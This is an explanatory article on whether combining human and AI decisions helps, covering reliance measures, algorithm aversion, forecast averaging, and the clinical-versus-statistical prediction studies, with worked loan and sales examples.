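# Perceived and actual benefit of combining human and AI decisions

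## Three ways to decide, and how their benefit is measured

In human–AI decision-making, a person and an algorithm work on the same decision. For example, a loan officer reads a computed credit score before approving an application, or a radiologist studies a scan that software has already marked. The algorithm may be anything from a short statistical formula to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT. Psychologists first compared how well people and algorithms performed separately. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found formulas more accurate than people. Experiments in which an AI system advises a person are more recent, and their number surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

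The perceived benefit of combining human and AI decisions is how much better people believe, expect or feel the combination to be. The measured benefit is the difference in scored performance between the combination and a stated comparison. Either benefit can exist without the other. People often expect the combination to be more accurate than the human or the AI alone, or feel more comfortable with it, but neither expectation nor comfort is evidence of accuracy.

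### The three set-ups

A bank has three ways to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan. A person and an AI model can each make this decision independently, as Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues note in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). In a human-only set-up, a loan officer reads the file and decides. In an algorithm-only set-up, a model built from past loans decides and nobody reviews the result. A combined set-up, which many sources call hybrid or human-in-the-loop, uses both. The bank might average the officer's estimate with the model's, or let the model decide the clear cases and send the officer the rest.

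The most common combination by far is the advisor set-up, in which the model recommends and the officer makes the final decision. It accounts for more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In laboratory versions, participants usually answer alone, see the algorithm's answer, and then confirm or change their own. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used such a sequence and 4 showed the advice from the outset (some did both). Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed the decision, though a real loan officer may never write one down.

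Whether a combination counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that it does better than either the person or the algorithm alone. If L is the share of wrong decisions, augmentation requires L(combined) < L(person), and synergy requires L(combined) < min(L(person), L(algorithm)). The two tests differ only when the algorithm is more accurate than the person, in which case synergy is harder to achieve.

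As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, augmentation is a reasonable standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where full automation is allowed, a bank could use whichever of the human or the AI decides better alone, so it has little reason to accept a combination that falls short of synergy. On average, the combinations in the Vaccaro meta-analysis achieved augmentation but not synergy.

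### One hundred loan applications

Suppose the bank tests all three set-ups on the same 100 past applications, whose outcomes it knows. Working alone, the officer judges 70 correctly and the model 85. The best result a combination can achieve depends on how those correct answers overlap. Both are right on 62 applications, only the model on 23, only the officer on 8, and neither on 7.

In the combined set-up, the officer sees the model's recommendation and may revise their own answer. When the two agree, the officer keeps the answer. When only the model is right, the officer switches to the model's answer in 12 of the 23 cases. When only the officer is right, they keep their answer in 6 of the 8 cases.

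| Who is right at first | Cases | Officer alone | Model alone | Officer with advice | Perfect choice between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Only the model | 23 | 0 | 23 | 12 | 23 |
| Only the officer | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct in total | 100 | 70 | 85 | 80 | 93 |

The combination scores 80, which is 10 better than the officer alone and 5 worse than the model alone, so the bank has augmentation without synergy. An officer who always picked the right one of the two answers would score 93. Of the 13 cases lost through imperfect choosing, 11 are due to under-reliance (rejecting the algorithm's advice when it is right) and 2 to over-reliance (accepting the advice when it is wrong).

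The combination gets 10 more cases right than the officer alone, because the officer makes 12 good switches and 2 bad ones. It gets 5 fewer right than the model alone, because the officer makes 6 good refusals and 11 bad ones. The officer can partly tell right advice from wrong, accepting 52% of the correct recommendations but only 25% of the wrong ones. That is not enough to beat the model, which is right in 23 of the 31 disagreements, while the officer is right in the other 8. To beat the model while still refusing 6 of the 8 wrong recommendations, the officer would have to accept at least 18 of the 23 correct ones.

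Researchers report these rates under several names. Relative AI reliance is how often a person whose first answer is wrong accepts right advice (here 12 of 23), and relative self-reliance is how often a person whose first answer is right keeps it despite wrong advice (6 of 8). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both and for the switch fraction, the share of all initial disagreements in which the person switches to the algorithm's answer (14 of 31, or 45%, for this officer). The switch fraction measures how much someone relies on advice, but not whether they should. A second officer could also switch 14 times, but in only 6 of the cases where the model was right and in all 8 where it was wrong. That officer would score 68, below the first officer's 70 without advice.

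Papers also count over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the person began with the right answer and gave it up, which gives 2 cases for the officer. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view also includes cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start and the person stayed wrong, which gives 9. The narrower count is better for measuring how advice changes decisions, since the officer would have got the other 7 wrong without the advice.

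Those 7 cases are also why perfect choice stops at 93, because on a yes-or-no question the two wrong answers are identical and choosing between them gains nothing. When more than two answers are possible, discussion may produce one that neither party had, so Hemmer and colleagues count this potential separately. In their example of 25 imaginary decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. Perfect choice would leave those 5 errors. The imagined team makes 9 errors, fewer than either member alone, so synergy does not require near-perfect choice.

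### What can go wrong in each set-up

With the officer alone, the bank gets 30 wrong decisions, and there is no advice to misjudge. With the model alone, it gets 15, including 8 that the officer would have judged correctly. Nobody accepts or rejects individual recommendations when the model decides alone, so neither under-reliance nor over-reliance can arise. But officers, managers or customers may refuse to use the model at all, and a bank that goes back to its officers drops from 85 correct decisions to 70. Uptake, the share of people who use an available algorithm or of cases in which they use it, therefore matters as well as accuracy. When the officer decides with the model's advice, the officer can rely on it too little or too much, and each new disagreement is another chance to do so.

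Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's decision or recommendation to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm's is at least as accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term for people who bet on a human forecaster even though a statistical model was more accurate. Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), means giving more weight to the same advice when people believe it comes from an algorithm.

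In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. The experiment measured weight on advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. For example, a loan officer who puts the risk of default at 40%, sees a model's estimate of 20% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 50%. Participants who believed the estimate came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 45%, compared with 30% among those who believed it came from other people.

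Some under-reliance on AI may reflect a general tendency to discount advice rather than algorithm aversion. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward another person's advice, as Logg and colleagues point out, although going halfway would usually make them more accurate. The officer who turned down 11 correct recommendations may distrust models, or may be just as reluctant to take advice from colleagues. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with human advice of the same quality, which many experiments do not include.

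### How researchers measure perceived benefit

Researchers can calculate measured benefit from decisions and outcomes alone. To assess perceived benefit, they have to ask people or observe what they do, and there are several ways to do each.

The most direct measure is to ask people how accurate they expect the decisions to be. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants forecast how well business students had done, and asked some of them how often the model's estimates, and their own, would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. These answers are in the same unit as actual accuracy, so a researcher can subtract one from the other. If the loan officer expects the combination to get 95 applications right and it gets 80, the officer has overrated it by 15 applications. The same study also collected confidence ratings on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot"), which can't be subtracted from actual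 accuracy in this way.

Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of accuracy, because people can like a procedure for reasons unrelated to its results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues measured participants' satisfaction with the forecasting process, their belief that the algorithm was superior, and their willingness to use an algorithm again. All three rose when participants could modify the algorithm's forecasts.

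Choosing a set-up puts something at stake for participants. In the business-student study, they earned $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles, and had to let either their own estimates or the model's determine their pay for all ten, so a careless choice could reduce their pay. But this all-or-nothing choice cannot measure the preference of someone who would use the model for seven forecasts and not for the other three. Willingness to pay for advice gives a finer scale.

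Finally, researchers can observe whether people follow advice, using weight on advice or the switch fraction. This also works outside the laboratory. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, by Yang, Bauer and colleagues, used this approach with customers of a large European savings bank.

These measures can produce different results for the same people, partly because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they were told the right answer each time. They rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed it 61% of the time on a fifth question. Part of the gap is probably because the fifth question was one on which they had been least sure of themselves,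 and a person can doubt an advisor but doubt their own answer more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Expectations and use also differ for combined advice. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, from human experts and from the two together. Participants expected the combined advice to be the most accurate but did not give it more weight. Measuring only their expectations would therefore have shown a perceived benefit that was absent from their use of the advice. The price people put on advice can also differ from how much they use it. In *Valuing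 Algorithms Over Experts* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2024), participants valued an algorithm's stock forecasts more highly than those of financial experts but then relied on both equally.

How much people appear to dislike algorithms also depends partly on the situation in which researchers ask them. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people show no significant preference between human and AI advice when they only evaluate it, but tend to prefer human advice when they must decide whether to act on it. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), put consumers' average aversion to AI at about a fifth of a standard deviation, with smaller effects in more realistic studies.

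There are three views on the benefit of combining human and AI decisions. The first is that people and algorithms make different mistakes, so together they can beat either alone. The second is that the more accurate party should decide alone, because the weaker one will more often spoil a right answer than correct a wrong one. The third is that people accept an algorithm more readily when a person has a say, so a less accurate set-up that people use may be worth more than a better one they refuse. Choosing between these views depends on five questions: how combinations perform against the better of the person and the algorithm alone, whether people can tell good advice from bad, whether people prefer combinations because they think them more accurate, whether users can see the effect on their own results, and whether other arrangements work better than the advisor set-up.

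## The view that people and algorithms together can beat either alone

An algorithm can be more accurate than a person overall and still be wrong in cases that the person would get right. Supporters of combining the two therefore argue that the person does not have to match the algorithm, and only has to correct some of its errors without adding as many new ones. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that companies should stop building AI models that imitate human experts and instead train models to do well where people do badly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also argues on safety grounds that somebody should be able to notice problems and overrule the system, because every statistical model makes mistakes and any computer system can develop a fault.

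### Where synergy could come from

Hemmer and colleagues trace the potential for synergy to two differences between people and AI. One is information asymmetry, where one party has information the other lacks. A radiologist may have spoken to the patient, while the model has only the scan. The AI can also have information the person lacks, as when a car's driver-assistance system uses laser sensors whose readings the driver cannot see.

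The other is capability asymmetry, meaning that people and models process the same information differently. People can learn a task from a few examples and draw on a general understanding of the world. A model needs far more examples, but it can learn from more of them than any person can and detect smaller variations. A person and a model labeling the same photographs may therefore mislabel different ones.

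Either difference can create cases in which only the person or only the AI is right. Hemmer and colleagues use "inherent" potential to mean what a team could gain by choosing between the two existing answers, and "collaborative" potential to mean what it could gain only through a new answer. In their example of 25 imaginary decisions, the team uses both kinds of potential and gets 4 more decisions right than the AI alone. It corrects 3 of the 8 errors that only the AI makes and 3 of the 5 that both make, but gets 2 decisions wrong that the AI alone would have got right.

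Combining a person's judgment with a model's can more easily produce an answer that neither gave when the decision is a number. If the true figure is 100, and the person estimates 90 while the model estimates 115, their average of 102.5 is closer than either estimate.

### The mathematics of averaging

Suppose that a manager and a model both forecast sales, and that neither is too high or too low on average. The manager's errors have a standard deviation of σH and the model's have one of σA. A combined forecast puts weight w on the manager and 1−w on the model, so its error is w times the manager's error plus 1−w times the model's. Squaring this and taking the average gives the error variance:

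w²σH² + (1−w)²σA² + 2w(1−w)ρσHσA

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. With equal weights, each party's variance is multiplied by a quarter, which produces the gain from averaging. The last term reduces that gain, and it grows as ρ rises.

If σH is 10 units and σA is 8, the model is the better forecaster, so the combination has to get below 8 to beat both. The table shows the result for four correlations.

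| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Error of an equal average | Best weight on the manager | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 39% | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 29% | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 15% | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0% | 8.0 |

Giving the less accurate party some weight helps only if ρ is below the smaller error divided by the larger, σA/σH, which is 0.8 here. If the model starts with all the weight, moving a very small weight w to the manager changes the variance by about 2w(ρσHσA − σA²), which is negative only when ρ is less than σA/σH.

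An equal average has to meet a stricter condition. In this example, it is more accurate than the model alone only if ρ is below 0.575. At 0.7 it is less accurate, although giving the manager a weight of 15% would improve slightly on the model. If the manager's typical error were more than about 1.7 times the model's, an equal average would be less accurate than the model even if their errors were uncorrelated.

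Bias makes synergy even harder to achieve. If the manager's forecasts are also 5 units too high on average, an equal average of the two forecasts will be 2.5 units too high. At a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error rises from 7.8 to 8.2, which is worse than the model alone.

### Averaging managers' and models' forecasts

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from business forecasting. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers' forecasts, simple statistical models' forecasts, and combinations of the two in five situations. They found that the combination outperformed both the manager and the model in all five. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, and tested the combinations on data they had not used to fit them. On average, the combination's R² was 0.09 higher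 than that of the better single forecast, a gain of 16%, which implies an increase from roughly 0.56 to 0.65.

Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule they called "50% model + 50% manager", which is appealing because it needs no fitting. The best weights depend on the correlation between the model's errors and the manager's, and a company rarely has enough past forecasts to estimate that correlation well.

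Averaging managers' forecasts with a model's can help even though managers' forecasts are often biased. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* splits an expert's forecast into a rule that an equation could reproduce from the available data and intuition that the equation cannot capture. A good model can follow a manager's rule of raising every forecast before a holiday, but a manager who has heard that a competitor's factory has closed adds something the model lacks. Only this second kind of contribution is information asymmetry in Hemmer and colleagues' sense.

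Other studies also found gains, but many used an easier comparison. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies of combining judgment with statistics. In one, combining analysts' judgments with statistical forecasts made earnings forecasts for 96 firms 5.2% more accurate. Combining two statistical methods improved accuracy by 2.1%, and combining two groups of analysts improved it by 0.6%. The formula predicts this pattern if people and models make less similar errors than two models or two groups of people do. In another study, combined forecasts of next-day warehouse demand were about 16% more accurate.

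These percentages compare the combination with the average accuracy of its parts, and a combination can beat that average without synergy. In the sales example with a correlation of 0.9, the equal average has an error of 8.8. That is better than 9, the midpoint between the manager's 10 and the model's 8, but worse than the model alone. Blattberg and Hoch used the right comparison, although Armstrong and Collopy point out that the study did not estimate how much the errors shrank.

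### Call screeners who saw faulty scores

In all of these forecasting studies, a formula combined the forecasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied people who had to decide case by case whether to follow an algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model computed from public records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or higher, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

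The county later found that faulty database queries had been feeding zeros into the model, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. No ethics board would have let researchers show workers wrong scores on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded in 11,802 referrals where they had a real choice.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had marked wrongly. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of these underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real risk.

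The workers paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory mark, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the workers could correct the scores because they heard the calls and could open the original records, which still showed the right history. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score might catch fewer errors.

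This is good evidence that trained people can notice some of an algorithm's errors in serious decisions, but weaker evidence for synergy. The workers offset some of the harm from a faulty model, but the study does not compare them with a working model that decides alone. Most of the scoring errors were also small, and the "correct" score was only a prediction of what would happen to the child.

### Experiments that change the two sources

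Hemmer and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone when they differ in information or ability. In each, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the average error, in dollars for the first experiment and as the share of wrong answers for the second.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
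|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, nobody has a photo | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| House prices, only the person has a photo | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |
| Images, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Images, complementary AI | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

In the first experiment, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI used each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of each house, and their error was 9% lower than the AI's, a statistically significant difference. The other participants had only a small advantage over the AI, which could easily have been due to chance.

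The photograph raised the inherent potential from $42,995 to $61,970 per house, and the share of it that participants realised from 34% to 45%. On balance, participants used the AI better when they had information it lacked, although they might have been expected to grow overconfident and disregard it. Their good corrections gained $27,860 per house, but they lost $12,789, largely by moving away from AI estimates that were better than their own, which left a net gain of $15,071.

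The researchers created this advantage by withholding the photographs from the model. Many current AI models can read photographs, so an estate agency could give the model access to them, and the person's advantage might disappear. Such an advantage lasts longer when it depends on facts that are hard to record, such as the tone of a call or something a colleague just mentioned.

In the second experiment, 144 people sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or airplane. Hemmer and colleagues trained an ordinary AI and a "complementary" one, which also learned from people's answers so that it would do well on images that people find hard. Each AI mislabelled 4 of the 15 images. On average, participants working alone correctly labelled only one of the 4 images that the ordinary AI got wrong, but about 3.7 of the 4 that the complementary AI got wrong. The complementary AI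 therefore offered much more inherent potential at the same accuracy. Participants realised 89% of that potential, compared with 58% for the ordinary AI, probably because a wrong label stands out when the picture is easy to recognise.

The equal accuracy partly resulted from how the researchers selected the images. On the full test set, the complementary AI mislabelled 34% of images and the ordinary AI 27%. An organisation that trained a model this way would give up some accuracy in return for errors that people can catch, and the person would have to make up for that loss before there was any gain. Fifteen images are too few to show whether this is worthwhile.

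In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) kept the AI's accuracy at 75% and varied only the kind of error it made. Their 58 participants were volunteers who classify blood vessels in videos of mouse brains as flowing or stalled. Working alone, the volunteers recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. One version of the AI made the opposite errors, catching 95% of the stalled vessels but calling many flowing ones stalled.

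Volunteers of middling skill gained most from this version. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, and 6 of the 8 beat the AI. The AI's "flowing" recommendations were nearly always right, so the volunteers had little to check there. About a third of its "stalled" recommendations were wrong, but the vessels in those cases were flowing, which the volunteers were good at recognising. Middling volunteers who worked with the other two versions reached only 70% and 72%.

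Skill mattered as much as the type of error. The weakest volunteers improved from 51% to 67% across the three versions, which is augmentation without synergy. The strongest scored 88% both with and without the AI. The 10-point gain is an imprecise estimate because the group that did best had only 8 people, but Inkpen and colleagues do show that an AI's usefulness to a particular person depends on more than its accuracy.

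### What synergy requires

When a person makes the final choice, synergy requires enough cases in which only the person is right and some way for the person to recognise them. Let h be the share of cases in which only the person is right, and a the share in which only the algorithm is. The person keeps their own answer with probability k in the first group and m in the second. If the answer is yes or no and the person never departs from an answer on which both agree, the combination beats the algorithm when

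h × k > a × m

At the bank, h is 8% and a is 23%, so choosing perfectly would give 93 correct decisions out of 100. To beat the model, the officer must be at least 2.9 times as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong. The officer in the example holds firm 75% of the time when right and 48% of the time when wrong, a ratio of only 1.6.

Better models raise this requirement. Suppose a new model gets 95 applications right, with 3 that only the officer gets right and 28 that only the model does. The officer would then have to be more than 9 times as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong. The view therefore depends on whether, as algorithms improve, people still get a substantial number of cases right that the algorithms get wrong, and on whether people have some clue to which cases those are. The hotline workers had the call and the records, the house-price group had the photograph,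 and the volunteers had an AI whose kind of mistakes they could spot. An officer who reads the same file as the model and doesn't know where it tends to fail has no such clue.

### Fixed averages and free discretion

A fixed average of the two forecasts can beat either one if their errors are not too similar and neither forecaster is much worse than the other, even when nobody can recognise the algorithm's errors. Critics can therefore object that Blattberg and Hoch's result is weak evidence about the advisor set-up, where a person sees the algorithm's answer and decides how to use it.

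The objection is sound, and forecasting researchers largely accept it. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advises forecasters to average the judgmental and statistical forecasts rather than combine them by judgment. Armstrong and Collopy likewise treat equal weights as the benchmark. They cite an experiment in which people gave too much weight to their own first forecast even after seeing how inaccurate it was. They also cite a field study in which US state governments with formal procedures for combining revenue forecasts were more accurate than those that weighted the forecasts subjectively.

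Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, compared the two approaches on the same data. At three manufacturers and a retailer, planners saw a statistical forecast of demand for each product and could adjust it. The researchers calculated how accurate the forecasts would have been if the companies had averaged the original and adjusted figures, either equally or with weights fitted to each company's earlier data. The table shows the mean percentage error on later data for forecasts that planners had adjusted.

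| Planners' adjustment | Statistical forecast | Adjusted forecast | Average of the two | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Planners did well when they lowered a forecast and badly when they raised one, a difference Fildes and colleagues attribute mainly to optimism. The retailer's planners also tended to confuse expected demand with how much stock to order. Averaging limited the damage from upward adjustments but lost much of the benefit of downward ones, and on this measure it never beat both of the forecasts it combined. A few extreme errors partly explain this, since the average had the lowest median error of the three forecasts for the manufacturers' upward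 adjustments.

This was not a fair test of Blattberg and Hoch's rule, because the rule requires two independent forecasts. The planners had already seen the statistical forecast when they adjusted it, so averaging the two forecasts only halved each adjustment. Forecasts that used fitted weights were more accurate than both the statistical and the adjusted forecasts in three of the four groups, so the planners did have useful information but often gave it the wrong weight.

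Discretion also lets a person disregard a model when they know it is wrong, which a fixed average does not allow. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 1,000 units and the manager knows the company is about to withdraw the product. The right forecast is close to zero, but averaging the two forecasts equally gives about 500. Similarly, a hotline that averaged the worker's assessment with the faulty risk score would have kept half of every scoring error. A fixed average is safer when both parties make ordinary errors of similar size, but discretion is more useful when the person occasionally has decisive information and can tell when they do. Some arrangements try to get both advantages by sending only selected cases to a person.

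## The view that the more accurate party should decide alone

In the bank example, giving the officer the last word over the model leads to 5 fewer correct decisions in 100. On this view, the bank should test both parties on the same past cases and let the more accurate one decide every case. Supporters accept that the weaker party is sometimes right when the stronger is wrong, but they doubt that anyone can pick out those cases well enough to gain from them. The average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, augmentation without synergy, fits this view, but the argument is decades older than AI advisors.

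### Clinicians against formulas

The argument began in psychology, as a dispute over "clinical" and "statistical" prediction. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts about a person mentally, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first comparison to 1928. The sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable for each one. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

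In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after a later correction to one study that Meehl had scored for the clinicians. The clinicians often had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from school records, aptitude tests, personality and interest questionnaires, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only school grades and one aptitude score predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

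By 1996, Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The clinicians' experience and professional training didn't make much difference to how they compared with the formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which reported the full analysis, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

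*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a real experiment similar to the bank example. Loan officers read financial information about 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and a statistical method 82%.

Practitioners often answered that comparing clinical judgment with statistical prediction was needless because they used both. Grove and Meehl reply that this avoids the practical problem of how to turn the facts about one patient or prisoner into one prediction. Using both methods changes nothing when they agree, and the practitioner has to choose between them when they disagree about a yes-or-no decision. A parole board, for example, has to either grant or deny release, whereas numerical forecasts can be averaged, as Blattberg and Hoch's were.

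### Clinicians who saw the formula's answer

Most of these studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show whether a person who sees the formula's answer can improve on it. Jack Sawyer addressed this in a 1966 review of clinicians, formulas and combinations of the two. Sawyer distinguished collecting information, for example by interview or test, from combining it, and found that formulas were better at combining it however it was collected. Clinicians who saw the formula's prediction and could change it did worse than the formula alone, according to Dawes and colleagues, who cite two other works with the same result. Sawyer suggested that clinicians could contribute more by recording their impressions as ratings for a formula to use.

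In one of the other two, Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in the results of a personality test. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the experts who had it were less accurate.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen then ran a similar experiment about baseball. Participants tried to pick past winners of a league's Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always choosing that candidate would have given 14 right answers, but participants averaged fewer. Those who knew baseball well did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used this rule less often. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this kind of combination in only a few settings.

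### Why a formula can beat its own experts

A formula can even beat the experts who supply its data. In a 1972 study, pathologists rated nine features of biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, and also rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had picked up useful information from the slides but weighed it poorly when they judged overall severity.

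A formula's main advantage is that it applies the same weights every time. A loan officer may treat a missed payment as serious in one file and overlook it in the next. Dawes and colleagues divide an expert's judgments into three parts: one that a weighted sum of the facts could reproduce, a consistent remainder that might be called intuition, and random inconsistency. In the research they review, only the first part was related to the outcome.

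If that is right, a formula that imitates an expert should predict better than the expert. Suppose an officer's risk ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with the bank's actual losses, and a weighted sum of the facts in the file accounts for 64% of the variation in those ratings. The other 36% comes from intuition and inconsistency, which are unrelated to losses. Replacing each rating with the weighted sum keeps everything that predicts losses but reduces the standard deviation of the ratings to √0.64, or 0.8, of what it was. The correlation with losses therefore rises to 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50, even though the formula was fitted only to the officer's ratings. Goldberg proposed this method in *Man vs Model of Man*.

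In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes argues that formulas beat clinical intuition even when their weights are all equal or set by rule of thumb. The expert's main contribution is to choose the right facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

The calculation fails if the officer's intuition does predict losses, as the intuition of Blattberg and Hoch's managers helped predict sales. Dawes and colleagues object that those managers knew things the models did not, whereas Meehl had required both sides to work from the same data. A model with the extra information might have won. That is a fair objection to a claim about how well people combine facts, but it matters less to a company that cannot record what its managers know.

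### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would overrule the equation, because a broken leg obviously makes the trip unlikely. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data used to build it.

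Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that such exceptions exist, but that clinicians think they see them too often and so change the formula's conclusions wrongly more often than rightly. At the bank, the officer overrules the model 17 times and is right only 6 times. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the model improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of those cases. Dawes, Faust and Meehl allowed that clinicians might gain from overruling formulas more sparingly, but said that nobody had tested this properly.

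Even a good clue can fail this test when the model is accurate. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 applicants in 100, and some unusual detail, such as a recent change of career, appears in 6 of those 10 files and in 9 of the other 90. The detail is six times as common among the model's errors as among its correct decisions, but an officer who overrules the model whenever it appears will correct 6 decisions and reverse 9 that were right. A broken leg is different because it determines the outcome almost every time, and few of the details that interviewers notice are nearly that reliable.

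Dawes tested for exceptions while serving on the committee that admitted graduate students in psychology at Oregon. A cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. The next year, Dawes told the other members that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly added anyone below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of the added applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. Dawes compared the cut-off with the committee's own opinions, so his results can't show whether either picked the best students.

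### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers' exceptions to an algorithm's ratings in 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on an online questionnaire. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training.

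Managers with the test therefore did better than managers without it, which is augmentation. Hoffman and colleagues also examined whether managers would have done better still by following the test more closely. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. Their data covered 91,000 tested hires and 445 managers, who on average made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7% less time, even compared with other managers at the same location.

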